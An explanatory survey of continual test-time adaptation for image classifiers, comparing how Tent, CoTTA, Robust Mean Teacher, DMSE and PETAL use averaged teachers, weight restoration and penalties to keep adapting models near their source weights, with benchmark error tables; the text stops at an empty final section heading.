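# Anchoring adapted models to source weights in continual test-time adaptation

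## What is continual test-time adaptation, and why hold a model near its source weights?

In continual test-time adaptation, a neural network keeps learning after deployment from the same unlabeled data it has to classify. This is meant to help with data unlike the network's training data, which it otherwise handles badly. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gets about 24% of clean photographs wrong and 82% of heavily corrupted ones. Adaptation can recover much of the lost accuracy as the network runs. But the network learns only from its own predictions, and over a long run these can move it so far from its original training that it performs worse than it would without adaptation. Some methods therefore try to prevent this by holding the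 network near its source weights, the ones it had before adaptation began.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) set out the problem in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. A source model is a network with source weights θ₀, trained on labeled source data. Test images arrive in batches. At step t the model, whose weights are now θₜ, predicts labels for the batch xₜ, and an update then changes the weights to θₜ₊₁ for the next batch. The model has no access to true labels or to the source data, which may be withheld for privacy or because the vendor ships the network without them. Meanwhile, the test conditions keep changing without warning, as when a car drives from sun into rain, or leaves a tunnel and its camera overexposes. Each prediction is scored as the model made it, so adapting late to a shift doesn't improve the score on images already misclassified.

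### Tent, the usual starting point

Most of the methods in this field build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed and which Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, call a pioneering approach. Tent trains the network to be more confident. For each image the network outputs a probability p(c) for every class c, and the entropy of that output,

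H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all of them. With three classes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the entropy is about 0.90; at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is about 0.39. Tent averages H over the batch and takes a gradient step to lower it.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions on corrupted images are more often right, and that heavier corruption raises entropy. Making predictions more confident should therefore improve them on the whole. But the gradient favors whichever class is already ahead, right or wrong, and a network that predicts "deer" with total certainty for every image has an entropy of zero, the lowest value the objective can reach.

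Tent limits the damage by updating less than 1% of the network's parameters. It works on the normalization layers, which rescale the features between one layer and the next. Tent replaces the mean and standard deviation that these layers stored during training with new ones, μ and σ, computed from the current batch. It then learns a scale γ and a shift β for each channel, so that a feature x leaves the layer as γ(x − μ)/σ + β. All other parameters stay frozen. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues limited the updates because θ is the only trace of the source data that the deployed model has, and altering it could make the model diverge from its training.

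This works well on a single shift at a time, though not always. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, Tent reached 44.0% error, against 49.9% for recomputing μ and σ alone. But going from one set of digit images, MNIST, to a harder one, SVHN, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. The ImageNet-C trials also restarted from the source weights for every corruption, which a deployed model cannot do unless it receives a signal that the shift has changed.

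The other common approach, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), is pseudo-labeling, which uses the model's own predictions as training targets in place of true labels. It is closely related to entropy minimization. The standard training loss for a target distribution q is the cross-entropy −Σ q(c) log p(c), where p is the model's output. If q is also set to the model's output, this becomes the entropy that Tent minimizes. The gradient has to flow through both q and p, because if q is held fixed at the model's own soft output, the gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. Much of the work on steadier adaptation is about finding a better source for q.

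### The test streams

A handful of benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C hold 10,000 small test images, in 10 or 100 classes, under each of 15 artificial corruptions (noise, blur, weather, compression and the like) at five severities. Continual experiments usually play all 15 at the top severity, one after another.
- ImageNet-C does the same to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, in 1,000 classes. Its 15 most severe sets, end to end, make a stream of 750,000 images, though some experiments take only 5,000 per corruption.
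- Recurring streams replay the same shifts. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, go through each sequence 20 times, with images of the same class bunched together in time.
- CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) comes from Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*. Each run has 7.5 million ImageNet images carrying two corruptions at once, one fading in as the other fades out, in a mix that keeps an unadapted ResNet-50 near 34% accuracy (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Recent work such as *RDumb++* (2026) still uses the Medium level, in nine streams of a million images each.

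### What happens without a pull

Wang, Fink and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C without resetting it. The table gives its error rates, in percent, at several points in the stream. "Batch statistics only" means the network keeps every weight at its source value and recomputes only μ and σ.

| | Gaussian noise (1st) | Defocus blur (4th) | Snow (8th) | Brightness (11th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
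|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.0 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 42.1 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Tent | 37.2 | 37.9 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 60.9 |

Tent starts out ahead of both plain renormalization and the untouched source model. It falls behind renormalization by the fourth corruption, does worse than the source model from the sixth onward, and misclassifies nine in ten images by the end. The difficulty of the late corruptions doesn't explain this decline, since brightness is among the mildest of the 15 and Tent's error on it is more than twice the source model's.

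The result has been reproduced, but the size of the effect varies. Marsden and colleagues repeated the experiment over five runs and saw the error rise from 37.3% to 93.7%. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, used a different network and saw a much smaller rise, from 40.31% to 57.28%. Their mean error of 40.87% was still better than their unadapted model's 46.75%. They also found Tent extremely sensitive to its settings: its average error on CIFAR-100-C was 35.25% with a small learning rate and batches of 128 images, and 98.51% with a learning rate ten times larger and batches of four. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang, Fink and colleagues saw hardly any harm on average (20.7% error, against 20.4% for batch statistics only). The 90.4% figure is therefore a bad case for a stream of this length.

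Adaptation can reduce accuracy more on longer streams. On CCC, Press and colleagues measured Tent's accuracy at 3.9% on Easy, 1.4% on Medium and 0.51% on Hard, compared with 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% for the unadapted ResNet-50.

### Three kinds of harm

Drift, the distance an adapting model has moved from its source weights, does several kinds of damage that are easy to run together.

One is forgetting, in which the model gets worse on the kind of clean data it was originally trained on. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that this matters because real test streams mix ordinary images with shifted ones. Good average results can hide forgetting. In the milder run by Kim and colleagues, Tent still beat the source model on average, but its error on clean images rose from 26.65% after the first corruption to 48.40% after the last.

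Adapting to one shift can also make a model worse at handling the next. Marsden and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent on 40,000 images of a single corruption, then tested it on 10,000 held-out images of every corruption. A learning rate of 0.001 helped more than 0.0001 on that corruption and similar ones, but it also did more harm on the others. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned the network with true labels. This seems to me an important result, because it means that training on a narrow range of data is enough to cause the problem, even without errors in the pseudo-labels.

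A model can also collapse, predicting only a few classes whatever the input. Hoang and colleagues formally define collapse as the probability of predicting any class in some set going to zero, even though those classes still occur in the data. One collapsed model they examined on CIFAR-10-C labelled nearly every animal "deer" and the vehicles "airplane". They think a collapsed model can recover only by returning to θ₀. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the word in the same sense. Press and colleagues use it more loosely, for any model whose accuracy has fallen below that of the unadapted one, so their counts of "collapsed" methods include milder failures.

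The causes reinforce one another. A new shift makes the pseudo-labels noisier, the model trains on the mistakes, and the slightly worse model then produces the next round of pseudo-labels. Hoang and colleagues reproduced this loop in a toy classifier with two overlapping bell curves. The classifier started with the correct curves, but when they flipped 10% of its correct positive pseudo-labels at each step, the two estimated curves eventually merged into one that covered all the data. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. Changing conditions speed up the process. Marsden and colleagues found that Tent stayed stable on most CIFAR-100-C corruptions when the same corruption was repeated, but grew steadily more biased toward certain classes when the corruption kept changing.

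### Measuring plasticity and stability

Plasticity is how well the model learns a new shift. The usual measure is online error, the share of wrong predictions on the stream as it arrives. Stability is how well the model keeps old abilities and avoids collapse. Its two measures are error on clean source data after adapting and error when an earlier shift returns.

Over a long stream, online error reflects both plasticity and stability. Tent's 37.2% error on the first corruption is a fair measure of plasticity, since the model has had little time to degrade, while its 60.9% mean error mostly reflects instability.

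Clean error is a more direct measure, but studies collect it in different ways. Kim and colleagues report it after each corruption. Marsden and colleagues alternate corrupted and clean stretches and let the model adapt on both, which is closer to deployment, but the model can recover during the clean stretches. The level of clean error matters as well as its trend. In Kim and colleagues' test, the clean error of CoTTA, which combines averaged teachers with random restoration, stayed at about 34%, while that of plain renormalization was about 28%.

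Repeating the same shifts is perhaps the plainest test, since the images stay the same and only the model changes. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method designed for streams where images of the same class arrive close together, through CIFAR-10-C 20 times. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the twentieth, compared with 43.5% for the source model. After a single pass, it would have looked like a clear success. Performance also declined on street scenes, though more slowly. Wang, Fink and colleagues cycled a segmentation network through fog, night, rain and snow ten times, scoring it by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On night scenes, Tent's score fell from 40.2% to 29.8%, while the unadapted network scored 40.3% every time.

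### How hard to pull, and where

These are reasons to pull the weights back toward θ₀, but useful learning also moves them away from it, and distance alone does not distinguish learning from damage. Without any pull, the model can drift as Tent did, but a pull strong enough to hold it at θ₀ prevents it from learning anything. Hoang and colleagues write that a larger penalty strength λ, the coefficient on a loss term that pulls the weights toward the anchor, guards against collapse but also limits how far the model can adapt.

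On CIFAR-100-C, a remedy has to beat the 35.4% error that a network with all its weights frozen gets just by recomputing its batch statistics. The source model's error is 46.4%, so a method that finished at 40% would beat it and improve greatly on Tent, but would still do worse than recomputing the statistics alone.

An anchor is whatever a method pulls the adapting model back toward, usually the source weights or the source model's predictions. Methods can apply this pull at different points in the update. Averaged teachers and predictions averaged over augmentations act on the targets, making the pseudo-labels more stable. Other methods act on the weights after each step. Stochastic restoration resets a random few to their source values, while weight ensembling moves all of them a small part of the way back. A periodic full reset restores all the source weights at once. A penalty in the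 loss can discourage the weights from moving away from θ₀, and a Fisher-weighted penalty does so more strongly for the weights that seem to matter most. The loss can also penalize differences between the model's predictions and the source model's predictions on the same images. In each case, the strength of the pull can be fixed in advance or change as the model drifts.

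## How do averaged teachers and averaged augmentations steady the pseudo-labels?

CoTTA, Wang and colleagues' method for continual adaptation, takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly changing second copy of the network, so one bad update doesn't spoil the next batch of targets. On hard images, it also averages that copy's predictions over many altered versions of the image. Its third component is stochastic restoration.

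### A slow copy supplies the targets

The slow copy is a mean teacher, and the copy that learns by gradient descent is the student. Both start at θ₀. For each batch, CoTTA goes through three steps:

1. The teacher outputs a probability q(c) for every class. CoTTA keeps these as soft pseudo-labels, so an image can count as 70% cat and 20% dog.
2. The student outputs its own probabilities p(c), and a gradient step lowers the cross-entropy −Σ q(c) log p(c). Unlike Tent's, this step changes all of the weights. The teacher receives no gradient.
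3. The teacher moves slightly toward the updated student: θ′ₜ₊₁ = mθ′ₜ + (1 − m)θₜ₊₁, where θ′ stands for the teacher's weights and m is the teacher momentum.

The teacher's top class is also the model's prediction. *NOTE*, a paper on streams in which similar images arrive together, reports that CoTTA uses m = 0.999, so the teacher moves a thousandth of the way toward the student at each step.

A single bad batch can change the student a lot but barely changes the teacher. When successive updates err in different directions, the errors partly cancel in the teacher's average. They don't cancel when they all point the same way, so if the student is biased toward "deer" batch after batch, the teacher will eventually develop the same bias.

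### Averaging over altered images

For hard images, CoTTA makes 32 random variants using color changes, warping, blur, flips and added noise. The teacher classifies all 32, and the mean of its outputs becomes the pseudo-label. Mistakes specific to one variant tend to average out.

CoTTA averages predictions over augmentations only when the source model's confidence in the original image is below a threshold, since Wang and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign of a large shift. According to *NOTE*, they recommend setting the threshold at the 5% quantile of the source model's confidence on source data, so that 95% of images like the source data are not augmented. The resulting threshold is 0.92 for CIFAR-10-C and 0.72 for CIFAR-100-C.

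The check exists because Wang and colleagues found that augmenting confident images can lower accuracy. A likely reason is that the variants are harder than the original. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class 0.97 on the original and on half the variants, but only 0.50 on the other half, where blur or warping has hidden something important. The averaged target is then about 0.74, and the student learns to be less confident in a correct answer. But if the source model is confidently wrong about a shifted image, the check keeps that image from getting the averaging it needs.

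### What each part adds

Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives error rates in percent at several points in the stream.

| | Gaussian noise (1st) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Fog (10th) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | 28.1 | 36.3 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
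| Tent | 24.8 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Teacher | 27.2 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| Teacher and augmentations | 24.5 | 26.0 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The averaged teacher lowers the mean error from Tent's 20.7% to 18.3%, and averaging over augmentations lowers it further to 17.4%. Averaging may not explain all of the first drop, because the teacher version also trains all the weights and Tent doesn't. Still, 18.3% is slightly better than the 18.6% Tent reached when it restarted from θ₀ at every new corruption.

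Averaging steadies the teacher but also makes it somewhat slower to adapt. Its error is more than two points higher than Tent's on each of the first three corruptions, but is lower later, as Tent degrades.

Glass blur and the three kinds of noise account for nearly nine tenths of the benefit of augmentation, while results on fog and contrast get slightly worse. One of the augmentations is a blur, which may help by smoothing out the noise.

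Some damage remains even with both kinds of averaging. On brightness, the error is 9.4%, compared with 8.4% for plain renormalization and 9.3% for the unadapted source model. Wang and colleagues also conclude that errors still accumulate at this stage, so they add stochastic restoration.

### How long the teacher remains an anchor

Writing out the teacher's update from the first step gives

θ′ₜ = m^t θ₀ + (1 − m)(θₜ + mθₜ₋₁ + m²θₜ₋₂ + … + m^(t−1)θ₁).

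The coefficients add up to 1, and the source weights' share is m^t. With m = 0.999, this share shrinks as follows:

| Stream | Steps | Share of source weights in the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10-C corruption, 200 images a batch | 50 | 95% |
| All 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, 200 images a batch | 750 | 47% |
| ImageNet-C, 5,000 images per corruption, 64 a batch | 1,172 | 31% |
| Any stream of 5,000 batches | 5,000 | 0.7% |
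| ImageNet-C, 50,000 images per corruption, 64 a batch | 11,719 | 0.0008% |

This helps explain the teacher's slow start on CIFAR-10-C. Throughout the first corruption, the teacher consists almost entirely of source weights, and its 27.2% error is close to the 28.1% of plain renormalization.

On a stream of 750 steps, then, the teacher really is an anchor. On a long one it becomes a slow follower. Suppose the student moves away from θ₀ in a straight line at a steady pace. After 750 steps the teacher has gone about 30% as far, and after 5,000 steps about 80%. From then on it trails by roughly 1,000 steps, however far the student goes. Nothing in the averaging limits the distance. (In the full CoTTA, stochastic restoration also feeds some source weights back in through the student.)

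Results on longer streams fit this calculation. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Roy, Moulick and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the full CoTTA on ImageNet-C at two stream lengths. CoTTA's mean error was 62.7% with 5,000 images per corruption and 69.7% with 50,000, while plain renormalization's was 68.6% and 68.5%. The longer stream helped at first, lowering CoTTA's error on the first corruption from 84.7% to 78.4%. But on brightness, the eleventh, its error rose from 36.6% to 62.2%, compared with 41% for the unadapted model. The order of the corruptions also matters, since CoTTA's error over ten random orders of the long stream averaged 65.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

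The source weights' share of the averaged teacher shrinks faster with small batches, because the same number of images takes more steps. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) tested CoTTA with ten images per batch. On ImageNet-C it classified 15.5% of images correctly, compared with 18.1% for the source model and 26.9% for plain renormalization. On SHIFT-C, a stream of 380,667 simulated driving scenes, its accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.5% for the source model. The step count can't fully explain these results, because small batches also make the updates and the batch statistics noisier. On SHIFT-C, recomputing those statistics alone lowered accuracy to 85.1%.

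Averaging the weights also doesn't help when the batch itself is misleading. In *NOTE*, CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 17.8% with the images in random order to 75.5% with images of the same class bunched together. The error of plain renormalization rose from 21.6% to 73.4%, while that of the unadapted model stayed at about 42%. A batch mostly of one class gives unrepresentative values of μ and σ, and a teacher that normalizes with the same batch as the student shares the resulting mistakes.

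### Robust Mean Teacher

Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, kept the teacher but changed the loss. Their symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term in which teacher and student swap places:

L = −Σ q(c) log p(c) − Σ p(c) log q(c).

The argument for it is easiest to follow with two classes, where p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for one of them. The derivative of the ordinary cross-entropy with respect to p is

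(p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero whenever the two agree. Suppose a mild shift leaves both of them right about an image but only 80% sure. Nothing then pushes the student back toward certainty, and another mild shift may tip the image across the decision boundary. The second term adds log(1/q − 1) to the derivative. At q = 0.8 this is about −1.39, so gradient descent raises p.

When p = q, the added term equals the derivative of the entropy that Tent minimizes. The symmetric loss therefore brings back some of Tent's push toward confidence, but the push is now toward the class the slow teacher favors, even if that class is wrong.

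Döbler and colleagues also object that the ordinary loss is lopsided. When the student's probability p is 0.99 and the teacher's probability q is 0.6, the derivative with respect to p is about 39, but swapping the values gives only −1.6. They conclude that a confident teacher has little effect on an unsure student. This part of the argument seems weaker, because the network's weights act on p through a raw score z, and dp/dz = p(1 − p) cancels the denominator of the derivative with respect to p. The derivative with respect to z is p − q, which is 0.39 in the first case and −0.39 in the second.

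In Robust Mean Teacher (RMT), the student also trains on an augmented view of each image, and the final prediction adds the student's raw scores to the teacher's because the student responds to a new shift sooner. Before deployment, RMT averages the source model's features over each class's training images to get one prototype per class. A contrastive loss then pulls each test image's features toward the nearest prototype and the features of its augmented copy, and away from the features of other images. The prototypes stay fixed, so they anchor the features. A warm-up trains the student and teacher on 50,000 source images before the stream begins. An optional source replay adds a batch of labeled source images to every update.

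Adding these parts in turn gave the following error rates, in percent. The last column also covers two datasets of natural shifts, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, which include sketches and paintings.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with ordinary cross-entropy | 18.8 | 32.1 | 65.9 | 43.7 |
| Teacher with symmetric cross-entropy | 17.9 | 31.5 | 62.8 | 41.8 |
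| + augmented view | 18.0 | 31.2 | 61.9 | 41.5 |
| + combined prediction | 17.1 | 30.5 | 60.1 | 40.2 |
| + contrastive loss | 16.7 | 30.1 | 59.9 | 39.5 |
| + warm-up | 14.5 | 29.0 | 59.8 | 38.7 |
| + source replay | 13.9 | 27.6 | 57.9 | 37.8 |

The symmetric loss helps on all three corruption benchmarks, most of all on ImageNet-C. But the largest gain on CIFAR-10-C comes from the warm-up, which requires source data, as do the prototypes and the replay. The fourth row uses no source data, so it is the fairest comparison with CoTTA. In that row, RMT is worse than the full CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C (17.1% against 16.2%) and better by two to three points on the other two benchmarks.

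A small store of source images provides much of the benefit of replay. On ImageNet-C, replaying 1% of the source data lowered the error from 59.8% to 58.4%, and replaying all of it lowered the error to 57.9%. Replay helped much more with batches of ten images, where Sójka and colleagues found that it raised RMT's ImageNet-C accuracy from 21.7% to 30.5%. Their own method reached 32.0%. It blends each test image with one of 2,000 stored source images, and blends the teacher's pseudo-label with the stored image's true label in the same proportion.

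Döbler and colleagues also varied m while using replay. On CIFAR-10-C, with 200 images a batch, raising m from 0.99 to 0.9999 increased the source weights' final share in the teacher from 0.05% to 93%, but the error rose only from 13.8% to 15.5%. The stream was short, and replay also limited how far the model drifted. The error varied more on ImageNet-C, where it was 64.1% at m = 0.99, 57.9% at 0.999 and 60.9% at 0.9999.

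A slowly updated teacher works best when the shifts build up gradually. When Döbler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-C corruptions from easiest to hardest, a teacher with the symmetric loss had 51.5% error, against 63.5% in the reverse order. With ordinary cross-entropy the gap was smaller, 61.2% against 66.4%.

### Correcting the teacher

RMT's error still rises on long streams, despite its extra parts. In Roy and colleagues' tests, a version with prototypes from real source data had 60.2% error on the short ImageNet-C stream and 69.9% on the long one, slightly worse than plain renormalization.

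Their own method, DMSE, resets the teacher to θ₀ whenever the student's average entropy drops below 0.2, which they take as a sign of overconfidence. It also varies m with the entropy of each batch. On the short stream, DMSE had 58.1% error, and 59.9% without the resets. On the long stream, it had 57.5% error with a varying m and 70.2% with a fixed one. So controlling the teacher matters most on the long stream, where, by the m^t calculation, a fixed average should retain little of θ₀. Resetting the whole model at regular intervals had lower error than DMSE on the long stream (53.2%) but higher error on the short one (60.2%).

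DMSE also does without source data. Its starting prototypes are the rows of weights in the source model's final layer, one for each class, instead of averaged source features. In Roy and colleagues' tests, RMT worked about as well with these prototypes as with real source prototypes. Some forgetting remains in DMSE, whose error on clean images after the CIFAR-100-C stream, with further adaptation switched off, was 24.4%, compared with 23.7% for the source model and 25.3% for RMT. Roy and colleagues attribute DMSE's forgetting to the varying momentum, which lets the model adapt more but also drift more.

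Another way to correct the teacher is to base pseudo-labels on clusters in its feature space instead of using its predictions directly. *GMM-COMET* (Schlachter and Yang, 2026) fits a bell-shaped cluster to each class and updates the cluster's center and spread with every batch. An image's pseudo-label is the class whose cluster fits it best, and training skips images that are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the known clusters. Two further losses limit how far the student's features can move from the source model's and from the teacher's.

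Schlachter and Yang tested this on streams whose classes differ from those in the source data, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones above. Where some source classes never appeared, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 38.4%, compared with 31.8% for their earlier clustering method, which had neither the teacher nor the two losses, and 19.1% for the source model. The two losses together contributed nearly three points. But on DomainNet, which has fewer and longer shifts, removing the teacher improved accuracy in the same setting, and Schlachter and Yang suggest that averaging had slowed adaptation.

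### The cost in computation

Tent needs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch. CoTTA also runs the source model to check confidence, and when confidence is low it runs the teacher on all 32 variants. With the student's own pass, that makes at least 34 forward passes. CoTTA also keeps three networks in memory. On CIFAR-10-C, the 32 variants raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

RMT needs much less computation, with two student passes and one teacher pass, plus another student pass if it uses replay. *SEVA* (2025) builds the effect of an ensemble of augmented images into a single training step to reduce the computation that augmentation requires.

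## What does randomly restoring source weights achieve?

An averaged teacher slows drift but doesn't limit it, so CoTTA also resets a small random share of the student's weights to their source values after every update, a step called stochastic restoration. Wang and colleagues were concerned that a model trained on a run of hard images might not recover when easier ones arrive.

### The restoration step

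Once the student has taken its gradient step and the teacher has moved toward it, CoTTA draws a mask M with one entry for each student weight. Each entry is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli draw). The student's weights then become

θ ← M ⊙ θ₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ θ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A weight whose entry is 1 takes its source value, and every other weight stays as it was. Wang and colleagues set p to 0.01.

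For example, suppose a model has four weights, p is 0.25, and the gradient moves the weights by +0.02, +0.01, −0.03 and +0.02 at every step.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Step 1, after the gradient | 0.52 | −0.19 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Step 1, mask picks weight 3 | 0.52 | −0.19 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Step 2, after the gradient | 0.54 | −0.18 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
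| Step 2, mask picks weight 1 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Step 3, after the gradient | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Step 3, mask picks nothing | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Without restoration, weight 1 would have reached 0.56 and weight 3 would have fallen to 0.71.

At p = 0.01, a weight is restored every 100 steps on average. CoTTA restores about 40% of the weights at least once during a single CIFAR-10-C corruption of 50 steps, and nearly all of them over the full 750 steps. If the gradient kept moving a weight in the same direction, its average distance from the source value would level off at about 100 steps' worth of movement.

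Wang and colleagues call restoration a special form of dropout, which switches off a random part of a network at each training step. Both use a random mask, but a dropout mask lasts for only one step. If dropout had switched off weight 1 at step 2, the weight would have counted as zero for that batch and then returned to its learned value of 0.54. Restoration overwrites the 0.54 with 0.50, and the model can regain the lost 0.04 only by learning it again. This helps if the 0.04 came from wrong pseudo-labels, but because the mask is random, it also erases useful changes learned from correct ones.

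The predictions don't jump when this happens, because they come from the slow-moving teacher.

### What restoration adds on CIFAR-10-C

Adding restoration to the averaged teacher and averaged augmentations lowered the mean error from 17.4% to 16.2%. The table gives error rates in percent and includes, for comparison, a version of Tent that restarts from θ₀ at every new corruption.

| | Shot noise (2nd) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Defocus blur (4th) | Fog (10th) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
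|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without restoration | 21.0 | 26.0 | 12.3 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| With restoration | 21.3 | 26.6 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| Tent with restarts | 23.5 | 33.0 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |

Nearly all of the gain from restoration comes late in the sequence. Restoration changes the average error by less than 0.1 points over the first five corruptions and lowers it by 1.8 points over the last ten, as expected if it undoes drift, since there is little drift at the start. On brightness, both kinds of averaging had left the model with a higher error than plain renormalization (8.4%), but restoration brings the error below that level.

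The small losses on shot and impulse noise come from reduced plasticity. The first three corruptions are all kinds of noise, so what the student learns from one should help with the next, and restoration erases some of it. The 0.3-point loss on shot noise could be chance. The 0.6-point loss on impulse noise is probably real, but it is much smaller than the three-point gain on contrast.

### Ten rounds of bad weather

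The CIFAR-10-C stream is short, so Wang and colleagues also ran CoTTA on the ten-round street-scene test on which Tent declined. The network had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in clear weather. In each round, it received 400 images from the ACDC dataset for each of the four conditions, one per step.

CoTTA's average overlap score (mean IoU) over the ten rounds was 58.6%, compared with 56.7% for the source model and 52.3% for Tent. CoTTA's score on fog also held steady, at 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0% to 61.8%.

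The m^t calculation shows that a teacher with m = 0.999 retains essentially none of its source weights after 16,000 steps. Restoration is therefore a natural explanation for the stability, but the experiment had no run without it to confirm this. The model may instead have changed very little, since the learning rate was an eighth of the network's default and CoTTA's advantage over the source model was about 1.8 points in the first round and no larger in the tenth.

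A later experiment suggests that the learning rate matters. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran CoTTA on a repeated day-to-night stream of simulated driving. Its mean IoU was 50.9% at the default learning rate and 61.5% at a rate a hundred times smaller. The source model's was 58.4%.

### How often to restore

Sójka and colleagues also varied p, on streams that repeat the usual test sequence 20 times. The table gives CoTTA's accuracy in percent.

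| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 73.1 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 26.9 |
| p = 0.01 | 53.7 | 24.8 | 35.6 | 13.7 |
| p = 0.001 | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| p = 0.0001 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 52.9 |
| No restoration | 52.7 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 |
| Batch statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 |

These results are much less favorable than those of the original ablation. On ImageNet-C, restoration adds at most 0.2 points, and at p = 0.01 it cuts accuracy by more than half. On CIFAR-10-C, it helps a lot at p = 0.1, but the model still does worse than one that keeps all its source weights and only recomputes its batch statistics.

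It is also odd that p = 0.01 does worse than p = 0.1 on all four datasets, since restoring weights more often should undo more of the adaptation. This may be because weights work in combination. At p = 0.1 the student stays close to the source model, and at p = 0.001 most of its weights have adapted together. At p = 0.01 it may have a mixture of source and adapted values that don't work well together.

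The best p varies by dataset, and finding it takes labels that a deployed model doesn't have. When Sójka and colleagues used the true labels to pick p separately for each dataset, mean accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 51.2% at p = 0.001. When they picked p on ImageNet-C and used it for every dataset, mean accuracy was 51.6%.

### Choosing the weights by their gradients

A random mask is as likely to hit a weight the model currently depends on as one it hardly uses. Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed a more selective rule as part of a method called PETAL. For each weight, PETAL squares the gradient g of the loss on the current batch:

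F = g².

This is a rough estimate of Fisher information, a common measure of how much a weight matters to the model's output. PETAL then restores the 3% of weights with the lowest F on the CIFAR streams, and the lowest 0.3% on ImageNet-C. The idea is that these weights matter little to the current batch, so restoring them won't undo the model's recent adaptation.

In the four-weight example, if the size of each step reflects the size of the gradient, this rule would always restore weight 2 and never restore weight 3. It therefore doesn't limit how far weights can drift if their gradients stay large. To restrain those weights, PETAL trains the network for a few more passes over the source data before deployment and records each weight's average and spread. During adaptation, a penalty in the loss discourages weights from leaving that range. The rest of the method follows CoTTA.

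Brahma and Rai's error rates on CIFAR-10-C, in percent, separate the effects of the penalty and the restoration rule:

| | Share restored per step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 1%, at random | 16.29 |
| PETAL | none | 16.37 |
| PETAL | 1%, at random | 16.16 |
| PETAL | 3%, at random | 16.51 |
| PETAL | 3%, lowest F | 15.95 |

The penalty without restoration does about as well as restoration without the penalty, and using both is only slightly better. The two look largely interchangeable on this stream, though PETAL's extra source training makes the comparison with CoTTA a little unfair. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) likewise credits the reliable gains of restoration methods to combining self-training with an explicit guard against forgetting, rather than to any single training loss.

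Choosing weights by F helps. Restoring 3% at random is worse than restoring none, while restoring the 3% with the lowest F gives the best result in the table. The differences are small but exceed the variation between runs, which is at most 0.04 points. The choice matters less on CIFAR-100-C, where PETAL's error was 31.62% with random restoration and 31.46% with the gradient rule, compared with 32.48% for CoTTA.

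None of this seems to have made PETAL reliable on long streams. Sójka and colleagues found that its accuracy after 20 repetitions of CIFAR-10-C was 56.3%, about the same as CoTTA's 56.0%.

### Restoring whole layers

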